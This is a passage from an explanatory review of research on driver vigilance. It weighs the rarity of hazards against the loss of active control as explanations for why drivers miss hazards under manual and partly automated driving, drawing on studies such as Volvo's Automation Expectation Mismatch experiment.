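In the last experiment, half the participants read a warning that people often miss rare events. The warning made no significant difference, but the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, since it had 16 people in each group and only five hazards per person in the condition where hazards were rarest. In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, Song and Wolfe (2024) combined these data with 48 other drivers' ratings of how hazardous each video was. They found that people missed even the most dangerous hazards more often when hazards were rare.

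Even a serious hazard may be ambiguous when seen for only a third of a second. Kosovicheva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody was driving or at risk, and that the effect might differ in continuous video.

### From rare hazards to a decline

These experiments compare sessions rather than the beginning and end of a drive. Rarity can cause a vigilance decrement only if people learn during the task that hazards are rare. That is plausible in a laboratory if participants practise with more frequent hazards than they later meet, as Mishler and Chen's did. Their criterion should become stricter as they learn the true rate, then level off.

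Experienced drivers already know that hardly anything on a motorway needs an emergency response, so their criterion for responding should be strict from the first minute. On real roads, expectation would therefore mostly lower detection throughout the drive, and it may explain less of any decline over time than it does in experiments.

The effect also nearly vanished when participants got no feedback after each clip. Nobody tells real drivers whether each decision was correct, but Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that drivers supply much of the feedback themselves by noticing that they did not need to brake. If so, they learn mostly from false alarms, which would teach them to respond less.

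### Separating caution from lapses

Lower sensitivity and lapses of attention can also make people miss hazards. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley point out in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* that hit and false-alarm rates are only two numbers, too few to estimate the criterion, sensitivity, lapse rate and how people guess during lapses.

The solution is to vary how strong the signals are and plot how often people respond at each strength, which gives an S-shaped graph called a psychometric curve. A stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, and a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because someone who isn't attending misses even the most obvious signals.

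The invented figures below show the share of oncoming cars that a driver reports as hazards, depending on how far each car has strayed.

| Driver | Stays in its lane | Just over the centre line | Well over the line | Fully in the driver's lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 7% | 50% | 84% | 100% |
| With a stricter criterion | 2% | 31% | 69% | 100% |
| With lower sensitivity | 16% | 50% | 75% | 99% |
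| Ignoring one event in ten | 6% | 45% | 76% | 90% |

The driver whose attention lapses is the only one who often misses a car that is fully in the lane. An experiment that used hazards of only one strength, such as cars well over the line, would produce similar hit rates in the last three rows.

In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley and Yamani (2021) applied this method to 99 young adults who judged the gap between two dots. By the end of the task, participants had a stricter criterion and lower sensitivity, and they tended to lapse more often. The loss of sensitivity seems to have contributed little to the missed signals. Gyles and colleagues write that such losses may lower detection rates only slightly, and that stricter criteria appear to account for most of the decline. Brooks, who ran the small Old Dominion pilot study, also sees little evidence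 in the 2021 results that lost sensitivity affected the decrement.

Later experiments found even less evidence of a loss of sensitivity. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, 2021), an online replication, found decisive evidence of more lapses and strong evidence of a stricter criterion, but only weak evidence of lower sensitivity. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* found no loss of sensitivity. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered replication, attributed most of the vigilance decrement to changes in the criterion and lapses.

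In the experiment on cognitive monitoring, participants saw four three-digit numbers at a time and judged whether the numbers came from the higher or lower of two ranges. Their attention lapsed more often over time, but their judgements became more precise when they were paying attention.

A lower d′ is therefore weaker evidence of resource depletion, since a few more lapses can lower the score even if a driver's ability is unchanged. Even a real loss of sensitivity would not prove depletion, because drivers who still had plenty of attention would also become less sensitive if they gave more of it to their own thoughts.

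These laboratory tasks used simple stimuli, though, and their results can't explain everything found in driving. In Greenlee's comparison, false alarms rose under automation, which neither a stricter criterion nor lapses in which the driver does nothing would explain.

### Rarity when the car does most of the work

In most comparisons of manual and automated driving, experimenters present the same hazards equally often in both. If drivers learn only how rare hazards are, they should become equally strict about what they count as a hazard in either mode. Expectation could then explain why detection declines in manual driving, but not why it declines more under automation.

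Outside the laboratory, automation reduces how often the driver has to act. If an hour of driving includes 60 events that call for braking or steering, and a Level 2 car can handle 59 of them, its driver has to respond once instead of 60 times. Kosovicheva and colleagues warn that semi-automated cars may create the kind of rare event that people handle badly. The driver also gets frequent misleading feedback, because 59 times an hour they see that they didn't need to step in.

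At this point expectation starts to look like complacency. A manual driver can believe that hazards are rare on a road, but a driver using automation may also believe that the car will deal with them. If that belief about the car leads the driver to look up less often than the hazards require, it is complacency as defined earlier, even if the belief is right 59 times out of 60. A driver who watches as carefully as before but waits longer to brake is a borderline case.

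An experiment could separate the two beliefs. One group might meet 10 hazards in a car that handles none of them, and another might meet 100 in a car that handles 90, so both groups would have to deal with 10 themselves. If the second group missed more of their 10, even though they met hazards far more often, reliance on the car would be a better explanation than rarity.

### What steering and braking tell a driver

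Drivers steer by looking where they want to go, turning the wheel and correcting the turn as the view changes. Lee and colleagues explain that manual drivers regularly shift their gaze between the distant road and the stretch just ahead to do this, and that where they look guides their hands. Drivers similarly use what they see to brake. A car ahead appears to expand as the gap closes, an effect called looming, and the driver presses the pedal until the expansion stops.

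A driver who is steering knows roughly what should happen next, so anything else stands out. Someone in an automated car sees the same road but has no steering movements of their own to compare it with. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* reports that drivers looked further ahead under automation and followed each point on the road for a shorter time. The paper suggests that without the predictions that come from steering, drivers are less certain about the car's path and compensate by looking further ahead. On that view, some changes in gaze under automation are attempts to keep track of the car rather than signs of neglect.

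Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which people using automatic steering looked further ahead than manual drivers. But when an obstacle had to be avoided, the people using automatic steering swerved more widely and came closer in time to hitting it.

Researchers often call the result being "out of the loop". Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, cite definitions by Merat and colleagues. A driver who controls the car and monitors the road is in the loop, and one who only monitors is on the loop. A driver who isn't monitoring is out of the loop, even if they are controlling the car. Merat and colleagues regard these states as points on a continuum.

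By these definitions, a Level 2 driver who is doing the job properly is on the loop, and a manual driver lost in thought is out of it. Other researchers use "out of the loop" more loosely. In *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, for instance, giving up control may be enough. The distinction matters here because drivers can stop monitoring even without automation, but only automation takes away control.

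### Drivers who looked at an obstacle and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, a 2018 study by Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo, is the best-known evidence that watching the road is not enough to prevent a crash. In the study, 21 of 76 drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at. Pipkorn and colleagues later analysed these drivers in more detail. Each driver supervised a Volvo XC90 as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h on a track near Gothenburg, with no other traffic. A safety driver in the back seat helped to simulate the automation.

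The researchers gave participants written instructions or classroom training beforehand about the system's limits, including that it might not respond to objects in the lane. If participants looked away for too long or too often, the car reminded them to watch the road. Thirty participants also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

After half an hour, the car ahead suddenly changed lanes to reveal either a garbage bag or an inflatable car, about three seconds before participants would reach it. They could first see the object from the top of a rise, at about 11 seconds away, but the car ahead then hid it. The automation did not brake, steer or give a warning.

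| Group | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 |
| Did not have to | 46 | 12 |
| Met the inflatable car | 30 | 8 |
| Met the garbage bag | 46 | 13 |
| Reported high trust that the car would cope | 46 | 21 |
| Reported medium trust | 4 | 0 |
| Reported low trust | 26 | 0 |

All but one of the 76 participants kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Keeping their hands on the wheel made no clear difference to whether they crashed or how soon they steered. This doesn't show that active control is unimportant, because holding a wheel that turns by itself is not the same as steering. Hands on the wheel may also help more with other failures, such as a car drifting out of its lane.

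### Failing to notice or failing to act

Most of these drivers seem to have noticed the object. Pipkorn and colleagues looked at video of each driver for the first sign of surprise, such as a changed expression or a stretched neck. This came on average about 7.5 seconds before the car reached the object, with no significant difference between drivers who reported high and low trust. But drivers with low trust typically began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching the object, and those with high trust 1.1 seconds before. At 70 km/h, the car covers about 16 metres in that extra 0.8 seconds.

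None of the drivers who crashed braked, about half never steered, and about a third never put their hands on the wheel. This looks more like a failure to act than a failure to detect the hazard, although the distinction isn't sharp. The drivers who crashed also tended to show surprise later than those who didn't, so some may have been slow to understand what they were seeing.

Misplaced expectation is the obvious explanation, since almost all the drivers who crashed said afterwards they had expected the car to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* concludes that looking at the threat is not enough and that drivers must also understand that they need to act.

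Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay with predictive processing, a theory that Engström, Bärgman and colleagues apply to driving in *Great expectations*. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts sensory input, and people deal with a mismatch by acting or revising the prediction. A driver who expects the car to brake also expects the obstacle to loom for a while first, so the looming does not seem wrong until very late.

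An experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, which Pipkorn and colleagues cite, supports this account. When the vehicle ahead braked, drivers whose adaptive cruise control had failed without warning were slower to brake than drivers using ordinary cruise control, which never slows for traffic. Both groups had handed over control of their speed, so the first group probably braked later because they expected the system to slow the car.

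The Volvo drivers' trust ratings are less reliable, because participants gave them after the event. Someone who has just hit a garbage bag has good reason to say that they trusted the car. But if the ratings are roughly right, they also suggest that the loss of active control was not enough to cause a crash. The 26 drivers with low trust had also gone half an hour without steering, and all of them avoided the object.

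There is also evidence of ordinary complacency. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis by Tivesten and colleagues, who found that 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the previous half-hour. These drivers may have both checked too little and waited too long.

The study had no manual drivers, so it is unclear how many people would have hit the object while driving themselves. Each participant also met only one obstacle, always after half an hour, so the study can't show that drivers got worse over time.

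Loss of active control does not readily explain why people miss hazards in tasks like Greenlee's, where drivers report hazards by pressing a button. A driver who sees a stopped vehicle and waits for the car to brake can still press the button. To explain a missed press, loss of control would have to make the hazard harder to recognise, not just delay the response.

### When the effect should appear

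Drivers give up control the moment they switch the system on. That fits the late reactions in Lee and colleagues' nine-minute drives.

But loss of active control could produce an excess decline only if its effects built up over time, perhaps because drivers lose their feel for the car's motion when they aren't using it. That is possible, but none of these experiments tracked such a buildup. Loss of control also can't explain the decline in manual driving, since manual drivers keep control throughout.

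### What the two causes predict

| Measure | Hazards prove rare | Loss of active control |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Unchanged | Lower, if a feel for the car's motion helps drivers recognise hazards |
| Response criterion | Stricter, with fewer false alarms | No clear change for button presses, but stricter for braking if drivers wait for the car |
| Gaze | Fewer places searched | Further ahead and more spread out |
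| Reaction time | Slower to report hazards | Slower to brake or steer, even after an early look |

The prediction that drivers will look around less when hazards are rare comes from baggage screening. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, when threats are rare, people look at fewer objects in each bag and declare it safe sooner. Drivers who expect few hazards might similarly stop checking side roads. Researchers who saw only the gaze data could easily mistake this for complacency.

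Rarity seems to slow responses as well. In a simulator study by Beanland and colleagues, which Kosovicheva and colleagues describe, drivers took longer to spot motorcycles when motorcycles were rare, and the same was true of buses. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people took an average of 0.28 seconds to respond to hazards in an experiment where every video contained one, and 1.67 seconds in another where only half did. Both figures are for hazards with a warning sound, but the experiments differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

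Greenlee's results, as Scanlon and colleagues describe them, fit an explanation based on the rarity of hazards better in manual driving than under automation. Manual drivers' detection fell but their sensitivity did not, as if they had only become stricter about what they counted as a hazard. A stricter criterion should also have reduced their false alarms, but there may have been too few for a drop to show. Nor would a stricter criterion prove that drivers had come to expect fewer hazards. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review, cites researchers who attribute such shifts to motivation and effort.

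False alarms rose under automation, whereas rare hazards should make them fall. Loss of active control could explain the lower sensitivity, but so could depletion or mind wandering. The late reactions in Lee and colleagues' experiment also fit a loss of active control, although misplaced expectation could explain them too.

Experimenters could test for expectation by telling drivers at the outset exactly how rare hazards will be and letting them practise at that rate. Drivers would then have little left to learn, so any decline due to expectation should nearly disappear in both modes, while one due to boredom or tiredness should remain. To test for loss of control, experimenters could have some drivers steer while the car controls its speed, and others control the speed while the car steers. If the excess decline depends on losing the link between gaze and steering, it should be smaller in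 the drivers who steer.
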